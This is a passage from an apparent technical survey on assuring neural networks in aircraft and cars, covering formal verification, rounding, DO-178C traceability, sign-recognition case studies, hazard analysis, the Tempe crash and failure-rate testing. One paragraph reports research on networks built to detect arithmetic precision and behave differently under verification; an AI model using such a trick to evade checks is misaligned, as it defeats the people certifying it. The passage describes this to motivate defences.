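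The researchers applied Mosaic to eight networks for vertical collision avoidance, each with 270 ReLUs. These networks tell the pilot to climb or descend, unlike those in ACAS Xu, which advise turns. Mosaic divided the problem into about 19,000 pieces, whereas a simpler method could have produced 39 trillion. For encounters with an aircraft in level flight, two networks were safe and six were not. In one counterexample, a network that had advised a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute suddenly advised a descent at that rate, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later.

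The researchers left "clear of conflict" advisories out of the two favourable proofs. A less thorough search also found dangerous encounters for both networks when the other aircraft was climbing or descending. Still, the method revealed faults that tests might well have missed. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. It did very well in trials, but the analysis showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, though it failed only under unlikely sequences of gusts.

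When a mission has a definite end, engineers can calculate bounds on the whole journey. Evans and Armellin (2026) do this for spacecraft in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*. They combine the neural network controller with the equations of motion and approximate the resulting paths with polynomials. Where a polynomial is too inaccurate, they divide the set of starting points and calculate a new polynomial for each part. They then bound a chosen result, such as the closest distance to a target, allowing for approximation error. Their examples are a rendezvous between two spacecraft and a flight from Earth to Mars.

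Both methods depend on a correct model of the vehicle. If the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the car may crash even though the network never leaves its envelope.

### Proofs about the wrong arithmetic

DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, allows developers to use proofs in place of some tests. They must show that their method is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true. Verifiers for neural networks have trouble meeting this requirement.

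Ordinary programming errors are one reason a verifier can give a wrong answer. In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, while an unfinished program had 955, partly because of a late bug. A developer could reduce this risk by requiring the verifier to produce a detailed proof that a simpler program can check. The organisers want to make such proofs compulsory eventually.

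The other reason is rounding. Most verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but the computer in the aircraft rounds, so a proof may not hold for the network as it runs there. For example, suppose a network adds its input twice to 16777216 and then subtracts 16777216. For an input of 1, a verifier could correctly prove that the exact output is 2, but with the 32-bit rounding described earlier, the computed output can be 0.

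Szasz and colleagues showed in 2025 that this gap can be exploited. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations and change their behaviour accordingly, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. A normally trained network is unlikely to contain such a mechanism, but rounding can still matter if its output lies very close to a limit. The competition's organisers ran into this problem when checking counterexamples. They now give full points to counterexamples that miss an output limit by no more than 0.0001, but do not count them as confirmed.

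The remedy is to prove the property with a margin. If the sign detector must score above 0.5, the developer can prove that its score in exact arithmetic is always above 0.51 in the region of interest, then prove separately that rounding never changes the score by as much as 0.01. The second proof must cover the actual number format and order of operations, which the developer already knows if they fixed them to make inference deterministic. Differences measured on test samples, like those for the helicopter weight estimator, would not be enough.

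## Traceability from requirements to trained weights

Tests and proofs show whether a component has the properties engineers have stated, but not whether they forgot one or whether the component also does things nobody wanted. For conventional software, engineers check for both problems by following documented links between requirements, code and tests.

### A complete trace in ordinary code

Take the crew-warning program from the previous section. Its requirements might look like this:

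| Requirement | Text | Comes from |
|---|---|---|
| System, S-4 | Warn the crew when the aircraft approaches a No Entry sign and may be unable to stop | Hazard analysis |
| High-level, H-12 | Warn if a sign is detected and either ground speed exceeds 15 knots or the brakes have failed | S-4 |
| Low-level, L-31 | Set "fast" to 1 if ground speed exceeds 15, otherwise to 0 | H-12 |
| Low-level, L-32 | Set "warn" to 1 if "sign" is 1 and either "fast" or "brakes_failed" is 1, otherwise to 0 | H-12 |

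A high-level requirement states what the software must do. A low-level requirement is precise enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. The programmer labels each line of code with the requirement it implements:

```
fast = (ground_speed > 15);               /* L-31 */
warn = sign && (fast || brakes_failed);   /* L-32 */
if (ground_speed < 3) warn = 0;           /* ?    */
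```

The tests carry the same labels. Two tests, at 15 and 16 knots, check L-31, and the four tests from the coverage example check L-32.

A reviewer can find anything that is missing by following the links downwards. If the programmer had forgotten the brakes, the reviewer would find no code for that part of L-32. Following the links upwards reveals code that has no requirement, such as the third line, which silences the warning below 3 knots, perhaps to avoid false alarms at the gate. The developers must delete this line or write a requirement for it. DO-178C calls a requirement that does not come from a higher one "derived", and developers must report it to the engineers responsible for system safety. Those engineers may well object to this one, since an aircraft without brakes can roll into danger at 2 knots.

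A trace proves nothing by itself, because anyone can type a label into a comment. In *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) argue that traces are valuable because they force people to think about why each piece of code is there. There is some evidence that tracing helps. In *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017), Patrick Mäder describes an experiment in which 71 people carried out real programming tasks, half of them with trace links. With the links, people worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

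### Where the chain breaks

The joint committee now drafting the aviation standard for machine learning first examined why the existing standards do not fit. It published its findings on 30 April 2021 as the Statement of Concerns. The American edition is SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), and the European edition is EUROCAE's *ER-022* (2021). The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), contrast machine learning with conventional engineering, in which humans design software that other humans can understand and the source code traces to functional requirements. In machine learning, a machine produces the low-level design, which is "not directly traceable to functional needs".

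The single layer shown earlier has 8,192 weights. Suppose the network is required to detect red signs. A reviewer who tries to trace this requirement into the layer will face two problems.

Requirements are hard to trace to individual weights partly because they share weights. In a network that recognizes signs, for example, a weight can affect the output for any image that activates its neuron, whether the image shows a red sign, a yellow sign or no sign.

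The other is that a requirement does not determine any weight's value. Let s be the sum that enters a ReLU. Doubling all the weights and the constant that produce s, and halving the weights that carry the result onwards, changes nothing:

½ · max(0, 2s) = max(0, s)

The 64 neurons, along with their weights, can also be arranged in about 10⁸⁹ orders without changing the output. Even with perfect requirements, a reviewer could not tell whether 0.37 is the right value for a particular weight.

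A training program could record which examples influenced each weight most. Aravantinos and Diehl consider such links useless because nobody can interpret the individual weights.

There is no agreement on what kind of document the weights are. The developers of the helicopter weight estimator stored them as a parameter data item. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel reject this category in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) because DO-178C would then require them to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, which they consider impossible for a large network.

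### Three demands behind one word

People who say that a network is not traceable may be missing any of three things:

- A specification: a statement of the right behaviour, from which a trace can start.
- A development record: links that show which requirements, data, training run and tests lie behind the released network.
- An explanation: a reason for each output that a person can follow.

A network can have a detailed specification, a sound development record or an explanation of its outputs without having the other two. The ACAS Xu networks have a detailed specification, because the table they replaced contains the right score for each listed encounter, but their weights are as hard to interpret as any other network's. A sign detector can have a flawless development record even though no one can write down what distinguishes a sign from everything else. A heat map, one form of explanation,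 marks the pixels that most influenced an output. It may show that the output depended mainly on the sign in one image, but it does not link any weight to a requirement.

DO-178C requires a specification and a development record. At Level D, the trace must cover only the high-level requirements and their tests, while from Level C upwards it must continue through the low-level requirements to the code. No DO-178C objective requires an explanation of each output. Engineers rarely miss such an explanation in conventional software because they can read the code.

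Newer guidance makes explainability a separate formal requirement, which DO-178C never imposed on ordinary software. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA wants developers to document the whole path from raw data to each version of the model. It also wants people to be able to understand the outputs of safety-related applications to an appropriate extent, and expects additional safety measures where full insight is impossible.

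### Data in place of written requirements

In Antoniol and colleagues' proceedings, Borg, Englund and Durán suggest three places where the trace from a requirement such as stopping for pedestrians could end when a network recognises the pedestrians. It could end in a "safety cage", conventional software that surrounds the network and that developers can trace in the usual way, but this leaves the network untraced. It could end in a simpler model of the network that humans can interpret, but then it doesn't cover cases where the network and the model differ. Or it could end in the examples used to train and test the network.

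Aravantinos and Diehl develop the last idea, arguing that developers generally cannot write low-level requirements for the functions that need a network. If developers could break "find the pedestrian" into steps precise enough to program, they would program those steps instead of training a network. The training software creates the network from the training data, the network's design and the learning configuration, which includes settings, random seeds and software versions. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore replace the low-level requirements with these three inputs.

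This makes the training data part of the specification. Each image specifies the correct output only for itself, unlike a written rule, which covers every case it describes. If an image is labeled wrongly, the requirement it sets is also wrong. Even after training, the network may give the wrong answer for some of its training images and so fail to meet some of its requirements.

Linking data to requirements is also difficult. If the system must recognise obstacles in cities, every image from a city can be linked to that requirement, so the link does not justify including any particular image. Aravantinos and Diehl propose an intermediate document, the domain coverage model, that divides "city" into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Developers link each image to a part and each part to the requirement. A part with too many images is too broad to be useful. If a part has too few,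 it may be too narrow to cover, or the developers may need to collect more images.

This is useful because it can reveal, for example, that a dataset contains no roundabouts. But a conference rejected the paper, and in one of the reviews that Aravantinos and Diehl reproduce, the reviewer points out the main weakness, which is that the method gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. A network trained on many examples of roundabouts can still fail to handle them correctly.

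### Deriving the domain from the data

The parts of an operational design domain are hard to list when conditions depend on one another in complicated ways. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, work backwards from recorded conditions. Each recorded condition, such as a combination of distance and speed, becomes an anchor point. A new condition x gets a score αᵢ(x) for each anchor, which is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The scores combine as

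α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − αₙ(x))

If two anchors give scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and the others give 0, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition belongs to the domain if the total reaches a threshold.

The researchers tested the method on aircraft collision avoidance, where they already knew the correct domain. For the system that advises climbing or descending, they used 622,110 anchors and a threshold meant to exclude at most about 10% of valid conditions like those recorded. More than 99% of the conditions the method accepted belonged to the correct domain. But it accepted only 59% of the conditions in that domain, and 46% for the system that advises turns, because the recorded data did not cover large parts of the domain.

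The method is conservative, which suits a monitor that must detect unfamiliar conditions, but it is less suited to checking a dataset for gaps. If no one recorded a landing in snow, the derived domain will not include snow, and the dataset will appear to cover the domain completely. A trace can expose an omission only if the requirement and the data come from different sources. Christensen and colleagues state that their domain shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. They intend it to support experts and do not consider it sufficient evidence for certification by itself.

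### Recording trial and error

Developers find a good network by trying designs and settings until the results stop improving. Aravantinos and Diehl propose recording these decisions, because nobody can interpret the trained network. Developers would link each new version to the previous one and to the scores of both, so a reviewer can confirm that each change was an improvement.

The record has to include the exact data. Ordinary version control handles thousands of images poorly, so tools such as DVC keep the images on a server and put only a small text file that identifies them under version control. The data, design and learning configuration completely determine the network only if the calculations are also repeatable, as the camel experiment showed.

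Aravantinos and Diehl note that a developer could also deliver only the final version and claim that it was a lucky first attempt. An assessor could require developers to work in small steps, such as adding one layer at a time, but some designs work well only after several layers have been added. Suppliers may also refuse to share the full development history because it contains trade secrets.

Even an accurate and complete version history may show that version 15 scored higher than version 14 without showing what version 15 does differently or whether it performs worse in snow.

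### Function that nobody asked for

Unintended function is behaviour that no requirement calls for, such as a line of code silencing a warning below 3 knots. A neural network can acquire such behaviour without anyone writing code for it.

At airports, a red sign at a runway entrance normally stands beside a line painted across the taxiway. Suppose a network learns to report a sign whenever it detects the line. It passes its tests because the test images also show the two together. If a crew then removes a sign for repair, the network still reports one there.

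None of the replacement traces would expose this fault, even though every image is linked to a condition in the domain, every test is linked to a requirement, and the version history is complete. In conventional code, a reviewer would find a line such as "if (painted_line) sign = 1" and ask which requirement it implements. Structural coverage, the other usual way to find unrequired code, provides almost no information about a network, as the previous section explained. Finding the fault therefore requires tests designed with it in mind, such as tests on images of painted lines without signs.

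The FAA uses "unintended" differently. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency calls a model's output intended when the input lies inside the operational design domain and unintended when it lies outside. A missing sign at an ordinary airport is inside the domain, so the false report would count as intended behaviour even though it is wrong. This definition is easier to apply because engineers can check whether an input is inside the domain, but it treats unintended function within the domain as a matter of error rates.

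### An airport-sign recogniser at Level D

*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, is the fullest attempt to apply DO-178C to a neural network. It describes a hypothetical system that reads airport signs while an aircraft taxies. The system scales each camera image to 128 by 128 pixels. A YOLOv2 network then draws a box around each sign and classifies it as a mandatory instruction (red) or information (yellow), and conventional software reads the text.

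The researchers consider three uses. A system that only reads signs aloud to the pilot needs Level D, because the pilot can still see them. One that can brake the aircraft needs Level C, and one that steers an aircraft without a pilot needs Level B or A.

For Level D, they examined 11 objectives for development and verification:

| Objective | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements exist | Wrote requirements for the network and counted the training images as part of them |
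| Safety engineers receive derived requirements | Treated every requirement as derived, since the study belonged to no aircraft project, and considered them all when choosing the level |
| Software architecture exists | Left it out, because they saw no need to divide the network into components |
| Code and parameter files are on the target computer | Left it out as conventional work |
| High-level requirements comply with system requirements | Considered it met implicitly, because one set of requirements served as both, and reviewed the training images |
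| High-level requirements are accurate and consistent | Reviewed the requirements and the training images |
| High-level requirements trace to system requirements | Considered it met implicitly, and reviewed the links from images to requirements |
| Code complies with high-level requirements | Tested the network on a PC |
| Code is robust | Tested it in poor light, in poor visibility and on objects with text that are not signs |
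| Code is compatible with the target computer | Left it out as conventional work |
| Tests cover the high-level requirements | Sorted test images into folders named after the requirements, and reviewed them |

The weights do not appear in this table. DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C, allows developers to use a model such as a block diagram as their low-level requirements and write the code from it. In their earlier paper, Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained network as this kind of model. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so nobody has to trace them. Level D is just as lenient with ordinary code. A Level D program could contain a line that silences its warning below 3 knots, and no objective would require a reviewer to read it.

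Some of the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. The system is required to recognise signs less than 75 metres away and up to 20 degrees to either side, but the network is required to handle only signs that are 10 to 30 pixels tall. At 75 metres, a camera that sees 20 degrees to each side covers a width of about 55 metres, so each of the 128 pixels across the image covers about 43 centimetres. If the image is square, a sign one metre tall would be 2 or 3 pixels high at that distance and would reach 10 pixels only at about 18 metres. The network could therefore meet its own requirement and leave most of the system requirement unmet. The researchers chose their numbers arbitrarily, but a downward trace is meant to catch this kind of gap, and they had considered the tracing objective implicitly met.

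The test results need similar care. The researchers kept 500 of about 1,000 flight-simulator images and used 30% of those for testing. They added about 50 real images from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network scored above 99% on the combined test images, against a requirement of 95%. But the score measures only the share of signs present that the network found, so a false detection next to a real sign would not lower it. The researchers also studied the failures on the simulated test images and retrained the network until it passed, which makes the final score less independent. Even a perfect result on 50 real images would be compatible with a true error rate of almost 6%.

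A real applicant could fix these problems with more images and better checks. The study therefore makes a good case that traceability requirements do not prevent networks from being certified at Level D.

### What changed for Level C

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues adapted the system for Level C by adding a second network and a monitor that compares the two networks' outputs. The second network, Faster R-CNN, differs from the first in its design, developer, programming language and the flight simulator used to produce its training images. If the networks disagree about a sign's type or position, the monitor marks the output as invalid. The researchers argue that this arrangement lets the whole system reach Level C while each network needs to meet only Level D.

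To compare positions, the monitor divides the area where the two boxes overlap by the total area they cover, and requires a result of at least 0.32. Suppose both boxes are 40 pixels wide and 15 high, and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other. They overlap in 300 pixels and cover 900 in total, which gives 0.33. The networks' positions for a sign can therefore differ by half its width and still count as agreeing. The researchers chose 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, not because they had worked out how large a disagreement would be dangerous.

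They also required the images in the dataset to come from three named airports and cover four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. A tool called DataTrace links tagged images to these requirements and charts the number of images for each requirement.

Such a chart can show good coverage even when the images have large gaps. The listed conditions allow 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations, and the 500 images for the first network can cover at most 500. There may be plenty of images for every kind of weather and every time of day but none of fog at dawn in Boston. The listed distances run only from 10 to 16 metres, so the chart would not show that images from 16 to 75 metres are missing.

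The researchers then went through 23 objectives that Level C adds to Level D. By their count, they met 14 directly and 4 by testing the trained network instead of the final code, and justified 5 by the use of two networks and a monitor. Their own table lists only four objectives in this last group, because they left the fifth out of the study as conventional work:

- identifying derived low-level requirements
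- tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones
- covering the low-level requirements with tests
- covering every statement in the code with tests

These objectives would normally reveal unintended function. The second network offers a different kind of protection, because if one network has learned to rely on the painted line, the other may not have, and the monitor will detect the disagreement. But both simulators reproduce real airports, where signs and painted lines appear together, so both networks could learn to rely on the line.

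EASA may not accept the reduction to Level D for each network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a lower level just because a network is part of a larger system. Having two different networks and a monitor is a stronger justification, but EASA would still have to accept it.

Dmitriev and colleagues report that EASA's guidance has no counterpart to the four objectives above. A developer who follows the guidance would not have to trace weights to requirements, but would have no prescribed substitute for finding unintended function. The researchers plan to measure data quality statistically, analyze the network's stability and robustness, and detect inputs unlike the training data. They also want to study how different two networks really are, and to qualify the tracing tool so that engineers can rely on its output. The system for aircraft without a pilot, which would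 need Level B or A, remains future work.

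## Hazard and risk analysis for a component that can be wrong without breaking

The chain of traces starts with a hazard analysis, which supplies the safety requirements and the assurance level. Traditional methods mostly examine the effects of a broken part, but when a neural network fails to detect a pedestrian, usually no part has broken.

Suppose a car brakes automatically for pedestrians. Its camera takes ten images per second, and a network marks the pedestrians in each one. Conventional code combines the results from successive images, estimates whether the car will hit someone, and applies the brakes if so.

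### From a hazard to an assurance level

Engineers start from the function, which is to brake when a pedestrian is in the car's path and at no other time. It can fail in four ways: the car does not brake, brakes too late, releases the brakes too early, or brakes for nobody. Engineers combine each failure with a driving situation in which it could hurt someone. Under ISO 26262, they then rate the combination on three scales:

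- Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive).
- Exposure runs from E1 (very rare situations) to E4 (situations that arise on almost every drive or take up more than a tenth of driving time).
- Controllability runs from C1 (at least 99% of the people involved could prevent the harm) to C3 (fewer than 90% could).

The standard's table gives a level for each combination of ratings, which can be found by adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. The ratings below are illustrative, and a real team might dispute each of them.

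| Hazardous event | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No braking for a pedestrian in town, with a driver at the wheel | S3 | E4 | C1 | B |
| No braking for a pedestrian in town, with no driver | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Hard braking for nobody, with another car close behind | S2 | E4 | C3 | C |

A missed pedestrian calls for level B if the vehicle has a driver and level D if it doesn't, even though the network makes the same mistake in both cases. Unnecessary braking also calls for a fairly strict level, so engineers can't make the detector safe just by having it report a pedestrian whenever there is any doubt.

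The C1 rating assumes that drivers watch the road as carefully as they would without the system. Drivers who have used a good system for months may pay less attention. If only 95% of them would still brake in time, the rating becomes C2 and the level rises to ASIL C.

### How aircraft engineers rate similar mistakes

EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean did this kind of analysis for a camera system that detects other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) rates the system's failures both when it advises a pilot and when the aircraft flies itself. Aviation has no exposure scale, but rating many failures twice, with and without a threat from another aircraft, has a similar effect.

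| Loss of traffic detection | System advises a pilot | Aircraft flies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Announced, no threat | Minor | Minor |
| Announced, threat | Minor | Hazardous |
| Unannounced, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| Unannounced, threat | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

Losing traffic detection without warning is hazardous for a self-flying aircraft even when no other aircraft is near, because a single further event, traffic on a collision course, would make the loss catastrophic. False detections can be catastrophic too, since the aircraft might pitch down close to the ground to avoid something that isn't there.

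The ratings for the advisory system depend on a stated assumption that pilots stay as alert to other traffic as they would be without it. The car's C1 rating depends on the same assumption, which is just as open to doubt here. The public version of the analysis leaves out the fault tree and the assignment of assurance levels because they are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how the ratings became requirements for the network.

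Daedalean and the FAA analysed a camera system that guides aircraft to a runway. They rated failing to detect the runway as only minor, because the system works in daylight and good visibility, when the crew can land by eye. They rated guidance that is wrong but looks right as major. Failing to detect another aircraft is worse than failing to detect the runway, because the crew knows the runway is there but may not know about the other aircraft.

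The landing analysis also separates kinds of error that a single accuracy score would combine. Besides false detections and misses, it lists late detections, temporary losses of a detected runway, and wrong position estimates. Each has its own type of target, such as the probability of failing to detect a visible runway for more than a given number of seconds. A pedestrian detector needs similar targets, because failing to detect a pedestrian at the wrong moment may endanger her even if the system detects her in most images.

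### Passing a requirement down to the network

An assurance level determines how rigorous the development must be, but not how many pedestrians the network may miss. Suppose a pedestrian crosses the car's path once per hour of driving in town, and an attentive driver fails to brake for one in a million. Without the system, the car would hit someone about once in a million hours. The manufacturer wants to reduce this to once in 100 million hours.

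Suppose a driver overlooks 1 in a million pedestrians who cross, and the detector has to catch 99 of every 100 of those. Together they miss 1 in 100 million. Without the driver, the detector has to achieve that rate alone, so its permitted miss rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million, a factor of a million. These figures are invented, but a gap of this kind is real.

The requirement for the car with a driver has a weak point, which is that the pedestrians drivers overlook are not typical. People in dark coats on unlit roads are hard for both a driver and a camera to see. If the detector misses 1% of all pedestrians but 10% of the ones drivers overlook, the car will hit people ten times as often as expected. Zhao, Banks and colleagues describe this problem in any system with a backup, since a hard case is likely to defeat both channels. The requirement should therefore specify which pedestrians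 it covers, and the test set has to contain enough of them.

### Errors without faults

Engineers often use a fault tree to divide such a target among the parts of a system. The top of the tree is the event they want to prevent, such as "the car does not brake for a pedestrian". Each event branches into its possible causes, down to basic events such as a failed camera. If any one of several rare causes is enough to produce an event, their probabilities roughly add. If all the causes must happen and they are independent, their probabilities multiply.

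A fault tree whose basic events are only the usual hardware failures omits the most likely reason for not braking, which is that the network does not recognise the pedestrian even though the camera, computer and brakes all work. Pai found a similar mistake in an earlier analysis of the aircraft braking system that looks for No Entry signs. The earlier fault tree treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function, but an alert can be missing while every part is available. He added an event for insufficient performance of the component that contains the network.

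An error of this sort is a functional insufficiency, meaning that a component works as built but is not good enough for the situation. The older safety standards concentrate on hazards from malfunctions, as Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) explain in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers road-vehicle hazards that come from limited performance or an incomplete specification.

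Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, circumstances that turn an insufficiency into a hazard. For the pedestrian detector, one might be an umbrella that hides a person's upper body. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They can deal with a known hazardous scenario by improving the detector or restricting where the car may use it. Unknown hazardous scenarios are much harder to deal with, and engineers can only search for them through testing, analysis and experience on the road.

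Some insufficiencies lie outside the network. Cima and colleagues show a 12-megapixel picture in which a helicopter occupies a single pixel. Training cannot make a network identify the helicopter reliably, because the picture does not contain enough information. A hazard analysis limited to the network would miss this insufficiency, which might be remedied by a better lens or a second sensor.

### Failure modes and control actions

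Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is one of the traditional methods. Engineers go through a system part by part and list how each part can fail, what follows, and what protects against it. For the pedestrian detector, the list might begin like this:

| Part | Failure | Effect | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Mud covers the lens | No braking | Check of image brightness |
| Memory | A weight changes because a bit flips | Wrong detections | Checksum |
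| Processor | It overheats and slows down | Late braking | Timer that detects missed deadlines |
| Network | It misses a pedestrian | No braking | None that follows from the failure |

The method works well for the camera, the memory and the processor, and a car with a neural network needs all three protections. The entry for the network, "It misses a pedestrian", is correct but does not help much, because the failure can have many different causes and a checksum or a timer will detect none of them.

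System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers list the commands that a controller can give and ask when each would be dangerous. A command can be dangerous if the controller does not give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. Then they look for scenarios that would lead to each case, including scenarios in which every part works:

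| Unsafe braking command | Possible scenario |
|---|---|
| Missing | The network does not recognise a person who is pushing a bicycle |
| Unnecessary | The network detects a person on a poster at a bus stop |
| Too late | The network's label keeps changing, and the code that confirms detections restarts its count each time |
| Ends too soon | Hard braking tips the car's nose down, the pedestrian leaves the picture, and the controller releases the brakes |

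In the scenarios for late braking and early release, the danger comes from how the parts interact. An FMEA that examines the network and the controller separately could easily miss it. Cima and colleagues likewise stress that safety is a property of the whole system in its environment, not of a sensor or a controller.

STPA also has limits. It produces no probabilities, and engineers still have to think of cases like the poster at the bus stop. For the detector, it makes sense to use FMEA for the hardware and STPA for the interactions between parts.

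### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board described its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 20 metres per second and was still more than 100 metres away. Braking at 6 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 33 metres.

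But the system kept switching her label between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. It assumed that a vehicle or a bicycle would continue along its lane, and that an unknown object without a history was standing still. None of these predictions showed her walking into the car's path.

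Uber's automated driving system recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid false alarms, Uber's engineers had programmed it to hold back emergency manoeuvres for one second, so it began to slow the car only 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, whose job was to intervene, had been looking at her phone. The investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor.

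No part of the perception system had to break for this to happen. Detecting an object 5.6 seconds before impact is good performance, and a wrong label in one image would have done little harm if the system had kept the pedestrian's earlier positions. The investigators also found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so the specification was incomplete.

Average accuracy on single images would be a poor measure of this hazard. A useful requirement would limit how often an object's label may change, or ensure that the prediction remains valid when the label changes. The crash also shows the danger of assuming that a person will prevent harm. The operator had little to do for most of each trip, so a C1 rating would have been optimistic.

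### How much testing a failure rate needs

Once engineers have a target for the network or the whole car, they have to show that it meets the target. The most direct way is to drive and count failures. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). A rate so high that a failure-free test would happen only 5% of the time satisfies

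e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After n hours without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

| Target per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one car | With 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

Aviation sets the last target for catastrophic failures. A single failure during the test increases the required time by more than half, because the bound rises to about 4.7/n. If the developer retrains the network to correct that failure, the count restarts from zero, since the new version may have new errors.

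The formula also rests on assumptions that are easy to violate. The test drives must contain the same mix of weather, roads and people as later use, and this mix must not change. Someone must notice every failure, even when the detector misses a pedestrian and the car does not hit them. The hours must also be independent. If a thousand cars drive the same sunny street all day, most of their hours add little new evidence.

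Two papers from 1993 established these limits for conventional software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that very low failure rates can't be measured because the tests would take too long. Combining several versions of a program doesn't solve the problem, because engineers would have to assume that the versions fail independently, and verifying that assumption would also take too much testing.

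Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

A component that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 99% chance of running another 10 hours without failure, but only a 50% chance of running another 1,000. Failure-free operation therefore supports confident predictions only for periods much shorter than the test. Nearly all the confidence in a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour must come from something other than testing.

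For the pedestrian detector, counting encounters is simpler than counting hours. With a driver, the detector is allowed to miss 1 pedestrian in 100, so engineers need about 300 independent encounters without a miss. That is feasible, provided the encounters represent the pedestrians that drivers overlook. Without a driver, they would need 300 million encounters, which would take one car about 34,000 years at one per hour.

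### Five images of the same pedestrian

Developers often hope to reach a strict target by combining several images. Suppose the car is travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 25 metres ahead. The car needs about 14 metres to stop, and it covers another 4 before the brakes take hold. This leaves 7 metres, or half a second, in which the camera takes five images.

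Suppose the network misses the pedestrian in 1% of images and one detection is enough to trigger braking. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the pedestrian in all five images is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. If they are fully correlated, the network misses the pedestrian in either all five images or none, and the probability of missing all five is 10⁻². The first probability is a hundred times lower than the driverless car requires, while the second is only just low enough for a system that backs up a driver.

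A small group of difficult pedestrians can bring the result close to the correlated case. Suppose the network misses 0.2% of pedestrians in every image, perhaps because they are carrying something large, and misses the rest independently in 0.8% of images. The average is still 1%, but the probability of missing all five images is 2 × 10⁻³, which is 20 million times the independent figure. Almost all of that probability comes from the difficult group, so taking more images would hardly help.

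Cima and colleagues describe two kinds of error. Some errors are isolated, and changing a single pixel might correct them. An isolated error in one image doesn't make an error in the next more likely. Other errors occur in sequences, across whole regions of the input space where training data were scarce or the task is harder. The traffic system, for example, consistently detected traffic cones as helicopters. A cone looks much the same a tenth of a second later, so the error repeats.

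Correlated errors also matter for the conventional software that processes the network's output, because standard methods for combining measurements over time assume that errors are uncorrelated. Cima and colleagues therefore want developers to measure performance separately in different parts of the input space, since average performance can be good even when performance in one region is poor. Developers can also test complete encounters and count how often the detector misses the pedestrian in every image of an encounter. This count includes the effect of correlation, so developers don't have to model it.

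Requiring more than one detection before braking reduces false alarms but makes misses more likely. If any of five images can trigger braking and each has an independent 1% chance of a false detection, the car brakes unnecessarily in almost 5% of half-second periods. Requiring three detections out of five cuts this to about 1 in 100,000. But if each image also has a 1% chance of missing a pedestrian, the probability that the car fails to brake for one rises from 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 100,000, even if all errors are independent.

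### From a flight-safety target to a single image

Pai's 2025 paper works through this whole chain for the aircraft braking system. A missing or false alert has minor severity, which allows one failure in 10³ flight hours. The fault tree gives missed signs a budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Because an aircraft encounters two signs per flight on average, Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

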